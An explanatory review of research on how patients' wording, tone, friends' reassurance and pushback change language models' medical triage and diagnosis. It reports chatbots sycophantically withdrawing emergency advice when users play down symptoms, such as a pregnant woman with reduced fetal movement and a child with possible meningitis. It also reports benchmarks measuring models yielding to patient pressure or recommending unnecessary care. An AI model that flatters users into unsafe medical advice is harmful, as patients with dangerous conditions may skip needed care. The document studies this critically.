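| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

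Dramatic language changed the most answers to all three questions. But putting a message in capitals, which leaves the words unchanged, changed 5.4% more answers about managing at home than noise did. Much of any edit's effect may therefore come simply from changing the text. The effect of dramatic language was about 6 or 7 points larger than that of typing errors and capitals. Hedging's effect was 3 or 4 points larger, which is within the margins of error.

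The dramatic versions were also 10% to 15% longer than the originals, while the hedged versions were only 4% to 6% longer. Yang and colleagues found that larger paraphrases flip more judgments, so dramatic language may have had a larger effect partly because it added more text.

The ranking of the edits is also uncertain. When the team repeated the test at temperature zero, gender swaps changed the most answers about managing at home (32.5%), while dramatic language changed 25.5%. These figures are hard to interpret because the same table lists a 24% change for unedited messages, which the team says it assumed would show no change at that setting.

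### What rose by 7 to 9 percent

According to MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, the models showed "a 7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions" for all nine edits. The paper's figure of 7% to 9% counts changed answers, in either direction, to the question about managing at home. Changes towards managing at home rose by about 5 points on average, and changes that wrongly kept a patient at home rose by about 4. Dramatic language raised these by 6.5 and 5.9 points, and hedging by 3.0 and 2.3. Typing errors raised the share of changes towards managing at home by only 1 point, well within the margin of error.

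These numbers also don't show that the models recommended less care overall. Gourabathina and colleagues counted changes that reduced care because they considered those more harmful, but they didn't report how many changes increased it. Readers can't work out that number by subtraction. For visits to a clinician, the average rise in reductions (3.8 points) is larger than the average rise in changes of every kind (2.8), so the first can't be treated as part of the second.

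Overall accuracy did not change, so if some patients wrongly lost a recommendation for care, roughly as many other answers must have gone from wrong to right. The team wrote that it wanted to show that responses change, and did not claim that any particular edit reliably shifts advice in one direction.

The edits also affected women and men differently. After the team inserted stray spaces, for example, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

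The team separately tested diagnosis on 1,333 exam-style cases. Clinicians had written these cases, so the team used only the seven edits that didn't change tone. Here accuracy did fall, by 7.5 points on average when the model read the case as a written vignette and by 7.6 when it interviewed a simulated patient over several turns. These drops are almost the same, although the team argues that conversation makes models more fragile. The results may differ from the triage results because a diagnosis can go wrong in many more ways than the answer to a yes-or-no question.

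### Physicians read the edited messages

*Sense and Sensitivity* contains 6,232 scenarios, each one version of a case. Ten physicians made 7,356 annotations, and five models gave more than 226,000 responses. Three of the models were from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B) and two from 2025 (DeepSeek-R1-32B and MedGemma-27B). They answered the same three questions as in 2025, but with a direct yes or no. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority vote of three physicians who had read the unedited case.

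The benchmark adds exam questions and other clinical cases to the cancer messages and Reddit posts. Only the messages and posts contain patients' own words, so only they have versions with a different tone. GPT-4o wrote these versions, and its dramatic style was much milder than the one used in 2025. The instructions allowed one or two intensifiers such as "really" or "very" in a sentence and ruled out capitals. For example, where someone wrote that their arms "sometimes hurt" after a sneeze, the dramatic version says they "really sometimes hurt".

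GPT-4o scored 91.7% on unedited cases from all the sources, and the physicians scored 90.5%. A dramatic tone lowered GPT-4o's score by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma never lost more than 3.6 points under any edit, but this stability counts for little because it scored only 74.2% on the unedited cases. Always giving the more common answer to each question would have scored about 84% or 85%.

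With dramatic wording, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 89.9% to 79.8% on the Reddit posts and from 90.8% to 80.5% on the cancer messages. The physicians' accuracy also fell on these messages, by about 5 points. The 91.7% score is not the baseline for GPT-4o's losses because it includes exam cases that have no dramatic version.

To allow for edits that had changed the case itself, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the majority of physicians gave the same answer before and after the edit. This excluded 9% to 27% of cases for the tone edits, depending on the question. On the remaining cases, the physicians gained an average of 0.8 points across the two tone edits and two gender edits. The average loss was 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama, 1.3 for MedGemma, 13.0 for Qwen and 14.2 for DeepSeek.

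The next table gives the changes for dramatic tone alone, in percentage points. They are calculated from the accuracies in *Sense and Sensitivity* and averaged over the three questions.

| Who answered | Reddit posts | Cancer messages | Both, where the physicians' majority held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | −5.0 | −4.9 | +0.9 |
| GPT-4o | −10.1 | −10.3 | −5.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −5.3 | −4.4 | −3.9 |
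| MedGemma-27B | −5.3 | +1.6 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −12.0 | −16.0 | −13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −14.4 | −19.6 | −14.8 |

Qwen and DeepSeek lose about as much in the last column as in the others, so changes in the medical facts are unlikely to explain their results. GPT-4o's loss nearly halves there, so much of it seems to come from cases in which the edit also changed the physicians' verdict.

The physicians' result in the last column can't show how easily tone sways a doctor, because the researchers kept a case only if the physicians' majority answer had stayed the same. That nearly guarantees that physicians look steady, though the restriction is a useful check on the models.

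### Would any rewriting have done the same?

The gender edits offer a rough comparison because they change a few words and leave the tone alone. On the Reddit posts, the physicians lost 5.0 points when the edit made the tone dramatic, 4.4 when it changed the patient's gender and 4.6 when it removed the gender. It seems unlikely that all three edits confused them equally.

A simpler explanation is the scoring. Three physicians answered each unedited post, and their votes decided the correct answer, so each was scored partly against their own vote. No physician saw two versions of a case, so the edited posts went to other physicians, who had no vote on the correct answer and would have matched it less often even without any edits. Dramatic tone by itself may have lowered the physicians' accuracy very little.

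The same comparison changes the picture for some of the models.

| Model | Dramatic tone | Gender swapped | Gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −10.1 | −5.4 | −7.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −5.3 | −7.9 | −5.7 |
| MedGemma-27B | −5.3 | +0.8 | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −12.0 | −15.3 | −17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −14.4 | −13.2 | −12.5 |

These are again changes in accuracy on the Reddit posts. Qwen lost almost as much accuracy when a 28-year-old woman was changed to a man as when the patient became more emphatic, and DeepSeek lost more from the gender change. Their large drops are therefore weak evidence that they respond to emotion, though good evidence that small edits can easily disrupt their answers. Only GPT-4o and MedGemma reacted clearly more to dramatic tone than to either gender edit.

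Unlike the tests by Yang and colleagues, the benchmark doesn't include a plain GPT-4o paraphrase that keeps tone and gender unchanged. That comparison would have shown how much of each loss came from the rewriting itself.

### Too little care or too much?

*Sense and Sensitivity* reports that most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and that edits often made this worse. This is compatible with the 2025 finding that edits made models withhold care from more people who needed it.

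Suppose that 60 of 100 patients need to see a clinician and 40 don't. A model sends 57 of the 60 and 8 of the 40 to a clinician. After someone edits the messages, it sends 52 of the 60 and 14 of the 40. The total barely changes, from 65 to 66, but the model now misses 8 patients instead of 3 and sends 14 unnecessarily instead of 8. Both errors increase because its answers have become less reliable. A researcher who counted only one of them would wrongly report that editing makes models neglect patients or makes them overcautious, depending on which error was counted.

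The studies also compare different things. Gourabathina and colleagues mostly compared a model's advice before and after an edit to the message, while the claim about unnecessary care is based largely on comparing models with physicians. A model can be more cautious than a doctor on every version of a message and still become less cautious when the wording changes.

Some of the apparent conflict could also come from differences in method. The models in the 2025 study wrote free replies at a temperature of 0.7, after a prompt asking whether they had enough information to answer. Those in the 2026 study had to choose yes or no, most of them at a temperature of 0.1. The studies had no models in common, and their dramatic edits differed greatly in strength.

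Even within the 2026 benchmark, the models erred in different directions. When asked whether a patient should manage at home, Qwen recommended less unnecessary care than several of the others but gave more harmful advice under some edits. DeepSeek often made both kinds of error in its advice on visits and tests.

In two messages from the benchmark, hedging changed the advice in opposite directions. In the first, a person with stomach pain blames a "somewhat spicy" lunch and guesses that this is "probably why". In the hedged version, the lunch is "possibly spicy" and "could be contributing". None of the five models recommended a test or another resource for the original, but all five did for the hedged version. In the second, a cancer patient has had difficulty and pain when swallowing for a week and asks whether this is a side effect. The hedged version mentions "some difficulty" and asks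 whether this is "likely" a side effect. With that wording, four of the five models stopped recommending a visit or a test.

The physicians' majority answers were the same for both versions of each message, but the edits did more than make the patients sound unsure. The first weakened a harmless explanation for the pain, which is a reason for slightly more concern. The second made the symptom sound milder and added a suggestion that the treatment was the likely cause. A hedge can make advice less or more urgent depending on whether it applies to the symptom or to a harmless explanation for it, and averaging over many hedged messages would hide this difference.

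### Why these physicians differed from those of 1993

Birdwell's internists were much less likely to suspect heart disease when an actress delivered the same script in a histrionic manner. The physicians in the 2026 study hardly seem to have reacted to drama. The simplest explanation is that they encountered much less of it, since an extra "really" in a typed message is easier to overlook than a frightened face and voice throughout an interview.

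The decisions in Birdwell's study were also specifically about the heart, whereas the physicians in the 2026 study decided only whether a patient should manage at home, see someone or receive some kind of resource. A doctor who had stopped worrying about the heart but wanted a blood test for something else would still have answered yes to the resource question, so a large change of mind could go unrecorded.

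Birdwell also used a single patient, whose story left the cause uncertain. The benchmark averages over hundreds of cases, and its physicians agreed with one another about 90% of the time, which suggests that many cases had obvious answers that tone was unlikely to change.

Where the benchmark uses majority votes, they make the result more stable still. If three physicians agree about a case, and an edit changes each one's mind independently with a probability of 10%, the majority changes only 2.8% of the time. The researchers also took a majority of three runs for each model, but this helps less because runs of the same model share the same tendencies. Voting reduces random variation but doesn't remove any effect of tone that the runs have in common.

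The two results are therefore compatible. A 2026 version of Birdwell's trial, with a borderline case and strongly emotional text, might well show that physicians do react.

### Typing errors and missing words

In the 2025 study, typing errors made advice about managing at home less stable but not clearly less cautious. Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older kind of language model for biomedical text, on much more heavily altered text. Some versions had typing errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the characters. Others replaced words with similar-sounding ones, such as "decease" for "disease", or deleted up to half of the words.

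Across 270 combinations of model, task, text damage and performance measure, performance improved in 38, fell by less than 5% in 113, fell by 5% to 50% in 104, and fell by more than half in 15. Deleting words did the most harm. In a breakdown of 72 of the combinations, the four worst drops all came from deletions rather than misspellings or sound-alikes. This makes sense, because a missing word is harder to recover than a misspelled one like "diabtes".

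In Joshi's tasks, the models labelled the sentiment of tweets, sorted medical abstracts by type of disease and answered questions about clinical notes. None of these tasks involved advice to a patient. A model can often sort an abstract correctly when only a few words are intact, but a triage decision may depend on a single word, such as the "not" in "not at rest".

Some of the improvements are also dubious. The dataset labelled one abstract about gallbladder cancer "digestive system disease". The model answered "neoplasm", meaning a tumour, which was reasonable but counted as wrong. When errors garbled the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model gave the dataset's label and its score went up.

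### Newer models

Few studies directly test how tone affects the medical advice of recent models. The closest is *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (June 2026), in which Shen, Wu and Yu tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max. In 40 cases they replaced clinical terms with everyday language, so that haematemesis became "I've been throwing up blood". Each of the four models kept its judgment of urgency in 37 of the 39 cases it had judged correctly in clinical terms. A small Qwen3 model with extra medical training changed its judgment in 10 of 34. However, vomiting blood is alarming in any wording, so this result is better evidence about the effect of vocabulary than about close calls.

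Shen and colleagues also added emotional phrases such as "I can't stop crying" to another 40 cases, but measured only how well the models picked out the medical facts. GPT-5's score on their index fell by 39% and Qwen3-Max's by 20%, while Gemini's rose by 40% and DeepSeek's by 25%. These scores need caution because the index penalises length, so an answer that grew from 100 tokens to 400 by adding sympathy would lose 23% even if it contained the same facts. The published scores, which run above 6, are also higher than the stated formula can produce, so the researchers must have rescaled them. Even if a model does pick out fewer facts, its advice may not change.

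Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a short emotional sentence before medical exam questions with known answers and gave them to Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. Accuracy barely changed, even when the sentence expressed extreme fear or anger. Sentences written by people had the same effect on Qwen3-14B as sentences written by GPT-4o. On school mathematics problems, paraphrasing the whole question in emotional language again mattered more than adding an emotional sentence. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 1 to 8 points, while adding a sentence changed it by less than 2.

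In these tests the emotion has little to do with the illness. A line like "I'm absolutely terrified of making the wrong decision here" could come from a student, and the case that follows is in ordinary exam prose. *Green Shielding* (2026) added a similar sentence expressing urgency and anxiety, and separately retold exam cases in the first person. Both edits changed some of GPT-4.1-mini's answers but had smaller effects than edits to the content or format of the question. For instance, hiding the multiple-choice options lowered accuracy on one exam by 22%.

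*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) found a larger effect. Emotional context lowered accuracy on medical reasoning questions in five of six versions of Llama and DeepSeek models. The unmodified Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, and it sometimes responded to an emotional medical question by suggesting crisis-support services instead of answering. That would be dangerous for a person with chest pain who writes "I'm terrified", because the model would respond to the fear rather than the chest pain. Training on the task reduced the sensitivity to emotional context.

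*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the broadest test of recent chatbots, varied which model wrote the messages but not their tone. Switching from messages by Claude Opus 4.6 to messages by GPT-5.4 changed average accuracy by only 0.8 points. In a version where the chatbots simply recommended a next step, they chose care that was too urgent in 39.6% of cases and not urgent enough in 1.4%, and they recognised 96.2% of emergencies.

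Recent chatbots lean heavily towards caution in psychiatry. If they do the same in other areas of medicine, an alarmed message could lead to more unnecessary visits but would seldom cause a missed emergency. Wording that makes an emergency sound minor would be more dangerous.

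## What happens when the symptoms are played down?

The best-known test of reassuring wording used ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for health questions on January 7, 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began sending it invented cases for their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Half of the cases mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor. This adds another person's opinion to the message without changing the patient's own tone.

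### A friend thinks it's minor

The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. Each of these 60 vignettes, or short case descriptions, had 16 variants. The patient was Black or white and a man or a woman, and the message included or omitted the reassuring statement and, independently, a statement about an obstacle to getting care. This factorial design includes every combination, so the 480 messages with the reassuring statement match the 480 without it in every other respect.

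Each message went into a new conversation between January 9 and 11. According to the study log, the underlying model was GPT-5-mini in its thinking mode. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

Three physicians had already judged the vignettes. Half of the vignettes had one correct level, and the rest were edge cases for which two adjacent levels were acceptable. For example, a patient with a suspected blood clot in the leg could see a doctor within 48 hours or go straight to the emergency department.

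| Cases | What the researchers counted | Without the statement | With the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge cases | Answers that differed from the baseline | 8 of 240 (3.3%) | 32 of 240 (13.3%) |
| Clear urgent cases | Under-triage | 20 of 112 (17.9%) | 15 of 112 (13.4%) |

The baseline is the answer to the same vignette with none of the manipulations. In edge cases, the reassuring statement made answers that differed from the baseline four times as common. The statement about an obstacle to care also added a sentence, but it raised the number of differing answers only from 17 to 23 of 240, which could be chance. So the content of the reassuring statement seems to matter, not just the extra text.

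### Why the odds ratio is 11.7

Ramaswamy and colleagues report the effect in edge cases as an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. The likelihood of a changed answer rose by 10 percentage points, but a reader could easily take the odds ratio to mean that a changed answer became almost twelve times as likely.

Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. Without the statement, 8 answers changed and 232 did not, which gives odds of 0.034. With it, 32 changed and 208 did not, which gives odds of 0.154, about 4.5 times as high.

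The published odds ratio of 11.7 is larger because it comes from a statistical model that estimates the change in odds within a single vignette, and answers change much more easily on some vignettes than on others. Suppose the answers to 24 of the 30 edge vignettes never change, while the answers to the other six change one time in six without the statement and two times in three with it. Each vignette has eight messages of each type, so the totals are exactly 8 of 240 without the statement and 32 of 240 with it. But for each of those six vignettes, the odds of a change rise tenfold, from 1 to 5 without the statement to 2 to 1 with it. A large odds ratio can therefore result from a strong effect on a few cases and no effect on the rest.

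### Which way did the answers move?

A friend's reassurance would be expected to make advice less urgent. In their replies to the journal's reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues report that 21 of the 40 changed answers in edge cases moved towards less urgent care, so the other 19 moved towards more urgent care. The abstract's claim that most shifts were towards less urgent care is therefore true, but by a margin of only two answers. The 40 also include 8 changes that occurred without the friend's statement, so between 13 and 21 of the 32 changes that occurred with it were towards less urgent care. The experiment is good evidence that the statement changed answers in borderline cases, but weak evidence that it made them less cautious.

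Most of the changes were also within the range that the physicians accepted. Only 3 of the 480 answers to edge cases fell below the lower acceptable level. For 24 of the 30 edge vignettes, the choice was between seeing a doctor within 48 hours and going to the emergency department. A patient would notice that difference, but both answers were acceptable by the study's standard.

A changed recommendation doesn't show how much a model's estimate of the risk has changed. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) separates a model's estimate of the chance of an emergency from the level of risk at which it refers the patient, and measures them by asking for the probability and the recommendation in separate queries. If missing an emergency is nine times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it makes sense to refer anyone whose chance of an emergency is above 10%. A drop in the estimate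 from 11% to 9% would then reverse the recommendation. ChatGPT Health gave only a recommendation and its confidence in it, so the friend's opinion could have either lowered its estimate of the risk or raised the level of risk at which it refers.

### The clear cases

In the clear urgent cases, under-triage fell slightly when friends played down the symptoms, from 20 to 15 of 112, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

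Of the 35 under-triage errors, 33 were in two emergencies, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that occurs when the body lacks insulin). ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, so there was little room for the friend's opinion to add errors.

The remaining urgent cases are more informative because there was ample room for less urgent advice. These ten vignettes called for a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and only 2 of their 160 responses advised less urgent care than that, although half the messages included the reassuring statement. One vignette described new chest pain on exertion, which closely resembles the tightness on the stairs. ChatGPT Health did not under-triage it in any of 32 responses, 16 of them to messages with the statement. On January 27 the team added four textbook emergencies: stroke,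 anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. All 128 responses sent the patient to the emergency department, with or without the reassuring statement.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that this kind of influence has little effect when the clinical signs are strong but can change the judgment in a borderline case. That fits the results, but the evidence is weaker than one might expect from 960 responses. One reviewer objected that the system was not really tested 960 times if most of the variations made no difference to its answers. The edge cases also come from only 15 scenarios.

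Some news coverage left out these limits. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reported that people who minimise their own symptoms, or mention friends who do, were more likely to get less urgent advice, but the study didn't test the first group. heise online's *ChatGPT Health* did specify that the effect occurred in borderline cases. OpenAI told Pulse, a British news site for health professionals, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

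### When the patient argues back

Patients may also play down a symptom after a chatbot has told them it is serious. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 on three health chatbots that organisations already run on WhatsApp. One supports teachers and parents of children with hearing problems in South Africa, another coaches women with diabetes in Kenya, and the third screens people in India for a breathing rehabilitation programme. Each ran in two versions, one on the medical model MedGemma and the other on ChatGPT or Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the users for up to ten turns and judged the conversations.

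In one Kenyan conversation, a user who was 32 weeks pregnant said her baby was moving less than usual. The chatbot correctly treated this as an emergency. The user replied that she had felt a couple of small movements earlier, and that babies sleep a lot. By the fourth turn, the chatbot had dropped the emergency advice and was telling her that a couple of small movements "can be normal". Another user was bleeding at 18 weeks and suggested that sex had caused it. The chatbot agreed that light spotting that stops quickly is usually not a problem. In South Africa, a child with an ear infection had developed a headache and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of meningitis. When the parent said the light seemed to bother him less, the chatbot called this "wonderful news".

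Mittal and colleagues describe these users as minimising their symptoms without adding any new clinical information, but some of the paper's examples do add some. "It's already stopped" is a new fact about the bleeding, and so is the child's being less bothered by light. A doctor would take these facts into account and still want to see either patient urgently, because neither fact rules out the danger. The chatbots gave them far too much weight. Other lines add nothing new about the symptom. For example, one user didn't want to go to the emergency department and "waste their time", a worry that Llanwarne and colleagues also heard from English patients.

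Before repairs, the Kenyan chatbot kept to its emergency advice in 2 of the 9 scenarios in which the user played down the symptoms. Afterwards, both versions kept to it in every such scenario. In the repaired conversation about bleeding, the user tried six arguments, including that there was hardly any blood, that she had no pain and that her partner was still at work. Each time, the chatbot told her to get the bleeding checked in person.

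The repair required more than new instructions to the model, because some failures came from the surrounding software, which decides when to end a chat or alert a person. That software could close a conversation when the user wrote "thanks", even if an urgent concern was still open, and its criteria for an emergency left out pregnancy. In a transcript, such faults look the same as a change in the model's judgment.

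The result after repair deserves some caution. The researchers added scenarios as they found failures, so the rounds of testing were not identical, and in the first three Kenyan rounds the chatbot's memory carried over from one simulated user to the next. A chatbot that never withdrew emergency advice would also get a perfect score, even if it ignored a user who had mistyped "18 weeks pregnant". The repair helped the South African chatbot less in the meningitis case. It refused seven times to say that waiting until morning was fine, but never recommended anything more urgent than going to a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

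The two lead authors work for UserTrace, which sells this kind of testing, and their co-authors come from the organisations behind the chatbots and the platform that hosts them. All of them stand to benefit from a finding that simulated users expose dangerous faults, which the developers can then fix. Still, the quoted conversations are clear enough for readers to judge for themselves.

### How often models give way

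Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user against the evidence. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) measured it in 20 models with 600 scripted conversations. In each one, a patient defends an unsafe belief for five turns, following the same script whatever the model replies. In a third of the conversations, the patient has symptoms that need care but wants to leave them alone.

| Turn | What the patient does | Answers that support the unsafe belief |
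|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about the belief | 5.9% |
| 2 | Cites their own experience | 58.5% |
| 3 | Cites friends or family | 39.0% |
| 4 | Cites an article, video or post | 73.4% |
| 5 | Demands agreement | 75.7% |

The models usually gave safe advice at first, so a test that stopped after one question would have found few problems. At the third turn, 46.3% of the answers neither supported the belief nor clearly rejected it, and this vagueness explains most of the apparent recovery.

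Models supported the unsafe belief most often in conversations about untreated symptoms. They did so in 55.5% of answers across all five turns, compared with 45.6% when patients wanted a medicine or treatment they shouldn't have. The rate over the whole benchmark varied widely by model: 21.9% for GPT-5.4-Mini, 34.7% for Llama-3.3-70B, 66.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 67.9% for the small Gemma-3-4B. The benchmark doesn't include the strongest models of 2026, so its averages are a poor guide to those.

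The scoring is strict, so an answer that gives the patient practical support for the belief counts as unsafe even if it includes warnings. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, scored the answers, and its scores agreed well with those of two people who checked 100 conversations. Every follow-up also applies pressure, so the benchmark can't show how many answers would have changed if the patient had calmly asked the same thing again.

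The share of unsafe answers fell from 58.0% to 43.9% when the model was told to resist pressure by ignoring any additional comments, opinions or corrections from the user. That instruction may be useful in a benchmark, but it would be dangerous in a real consultation. The patient with the popping ear mentioned the orange discharge only late in the visit, and a model that followed the instruction literally would have ignored it.

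Sycophancy can also push advice towards too much medical care. In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the patient insists on something unnecessary: a brain scan for a migraine, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection or opioids for a strained back. The 19 models, all from October 2025 or earlier, played the doctor for ten exchanges, with the relevant guideline and an instruction to follow it. Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in in all 75 conversations, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini never did. GPT-5 always refused antibiotics and opioids but agreed to the scan in 52% of the conversations about headaches.

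The patients' choice among five tactics made almost no difference. Expressing fear worked in 36.1% of conversations and citing studies in 39.3%, with the other three slightly lower. Results varied far more between models, so a model that yields to frightened patients will probably yield to stubborn ones too.

Together, the two benchmarks suggest that a sycophantic model shifts its advice towards what the user seems to want, rather than consistently favouring too much or too little care. It recommends a scan to someone who is frightened of a brain tumour, and tells someone who would rather not go to hospital that they can stay at home.

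### Where the agreement may come from

Developers train chatbots partly by having people compare several answers to the same message, then making the model more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. Peng and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation for sycophancy, although they didn't test it. In their sample, newer and more capable models were not consistently better at resisting. GPT-5-mini gave in more often than the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano (46.7% versus 9.3%).

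The same preference makes the fault hard to notice once a chatbot is in use. Mittal and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated sycophantic answers as better and more trustworthy. A woman who hopes her bleeding is harmless will probably be pleased when a chatbot agrees and give the dangerous answer a high rating.

The ChatGPT Health result may have a cause other than sycophancy. The friends' opinion came at the start of a single message, and the patient didn't ask the system to agree with it. Sycophancy should also have moved the changed answers mostly towards less urgent care, but some moved towards more urgent care.

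### Holding on to the opening complaint

In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (September 2026), Srirag, Zhao and colleagues found that models gave too little weight to evidence that came after a patient's chief complaint. A model that gives way as easily as those above might seem to have nearly the opposite problem, giving too much weight to whatever came last. The researchers gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. The models chose one of five urgency levels after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint, and again at four later points.

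The researchers scored agreement with the correct level on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and large errors lower the score more than small ones. Given a complete written record, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They scored lower on the conversations, and giving them more of each conversation did not significantly improve their scores. Deleting the opening turns lowered the scores by 0.02 to 0.21, but deleting later ones made almost no difference.

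The models could find the important facts in the later turns when asked, but they didn't use them well. In the four models whose probabilities the researchers could read, the typical probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on, by about half in the least affected model and by more than 80% in the most affected. Three clinicians judged 50 of the conversations and could choose when to commit to an answer. They usually waited for the later turns and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.30 under the same rules.

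Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring, which usually means relying too much on whatever comes first. But when they moved the opening exchange to the end of the conversation, the models did as well as usual once they reached it. The models seem to depend more on the content of the complaint than on its position.

These results are compatible with the ones on sycophancy. The later turns in a triage conversation add facts such as pulse, medical history and medicines, with nobody pressing for a particular answer, whereas the later turns in MedPRESS add little except pressure. A model could easily underuse new facts and overreact to pressure, which would be the worst combination for a patient who plays down their symptoms. "It's probably just a pulled muscle" would strongly influence the advice, and later details that point to a clot would do too little to correct it. No one has tested that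 sequence directly, since Srirag's team didn't vary how serious the opening complaint sounded.

### Harmless-sounding openings

The closest test is in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026), for which some of the *CARE-BENCH* researchers wrote four cases that begin with a few misspelled words. One patient types "leg sore maybe pulled it" and only later mentions a swollen calf, a long journey and birth control, which together suggest a clot. Another is vomiting and blames food poisoning, but has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection. The researchers use "preformulation gap" to mean the distance between such an opening and a problem that a clinician could act on.

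In July 2026 they ran the cases on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. All three models suggested treatments for a muscle strain to the patient with the sore leg, but they responded to the patient who wrote only "chest hurt" with emergency warnings and questions. This suggests that a harmless-sounding opening makes a model less cautious, but the cases also involve different symptoms, so a proper comparison would open the same case in both ways.

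All of the models recognized the danger once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin or the swollen calf, and they recommended more urgent care. They also corrected the patient's risky plans in 8 of 9 instances. In the exception, a 60-year-old with stomach pain planned "to drink and sleep". OpenAI's model interpreted this as drinking water and approved of small sips.

When Hua and colleagues instructed the models to ask the questions most likely to change the urgency before giving advice, none of the 12 first replies started with home care. To test whether the models asked the right questions, the researchers also used a simulated patient who revealed medical facts only when asked. The long car journey came up in all six conversations about the sore leg. The diabetes came up in one of the three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it, until the script had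 the patient mention the skipped insulin. That difference means little with so few runs. But a patient who thinks they have food poisoning has no reason to mention their diabetes, and a model can ask several sensible questions about vomiting without finding out about it.

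## Do models diagnose less accurately when patients tell the story in their own voice?

Most of the experiments described so far change one feature of a message, such as its tone or a friend's opinion. A patient's own account differs from a doctor's note in many ways at once, and Singh and colleagues measured the combined effect of these differences on diagnosis. They compared the clinical versions of their 1,000 exam cases with the two versions in a patient's voice, which they call socioeconomic (money and work) and cultural (family and tradition).

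### Twelve models and three voices

The cases come from MedQA, a public set of questions for the US medical licensing exam. Twelve open models, which anyone can download and run, answered every question in all three voices, choosing from four options each time. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and have 3 billion to 24 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They always output the most probable token, so random sampling can't explain differences in their answers.

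| Model | Clinical | Socioeconomic | Cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 63.5% | 54.6% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8% | 50.4% | 54.5% |
| MedGemma-4B | 66.7% | 55.4% | 51.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.0% | 47.1% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.2% | 59.9% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 75.2% | 65.3% | 61.8% |

Every model diagnosed less accurately in both of the patients' voices. The pooled drop in accuracy was 9.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 11.0), which means 26% more wrong answers.

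Larger models gave more correct answers overall, but their accuracy fell no less when the patient told the story. The largest, Mistral-Small-24B, scored lower in either patient's voice than Llama-3.2-3B did in the clinical voice. But a sample of twelve models could miss a modest benefit of size, and none of these models is close to the strongest commercial ones.

### A shopkeeper with dementia

In one case, a son brings in his 53-year-old father, a shopkeeper. For eight months the father has been irritable, forgetful, confused about money and short of words. He is rude to customers and has accused one of using black magic on the shop. The correct answer is Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia, which typically begins with changes in behaviour or language.

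The clinical version states that the patient has no hallucinations. In the cultural version, he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Of the 11 models that Singh and colleagues counted, 8 chose Pick's disease for the clinical version. For the cultural version, only 2 chose Pick's disease, and 8 chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes hallucinations. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models mistook a metaphor for a symptom, apparently giving more weight to the word "spirits" than to the word "not".

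The socioeconomic version casts doubt on this explanation. It doesn't mention spirits, the man says he "ain't seeing things", and it ends with the complete original exam text, including the line about hallucinations. Yet the models' answers split the same way as for the cultural version, with 8 for Lewy body dementia, 2 for Pick's disease and 1 for Huntington's disease.

Two other differences may have contributed. The clinical retelling describes "social disinhibition" and "executive dysfunction", which are textbook features of frontotemporal dementia, while the original describes only rudeness and trouble with finances. This leaves a model less to work out in the clinical version. In the socioeconomic version, the man is frightened by his own behaviour and admits that his accusation "sounds crazy". People with frontotemporal dementia often don't notice that they have changed, so the first-person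 retelling weakened the evidence for the diagnosis by having the patient describe the change so clearly.

The first of these differences matters for the whole study because Singh and colleagues measure the penalty against the clinical retelling, not the original exam text. If Gemini often replaced plain descriptions with diagnostic terms when it wrote the clinical versions, some of the 9.6-point gap exists because those versions became easier to diagnose, not because the patients' versions became harder.

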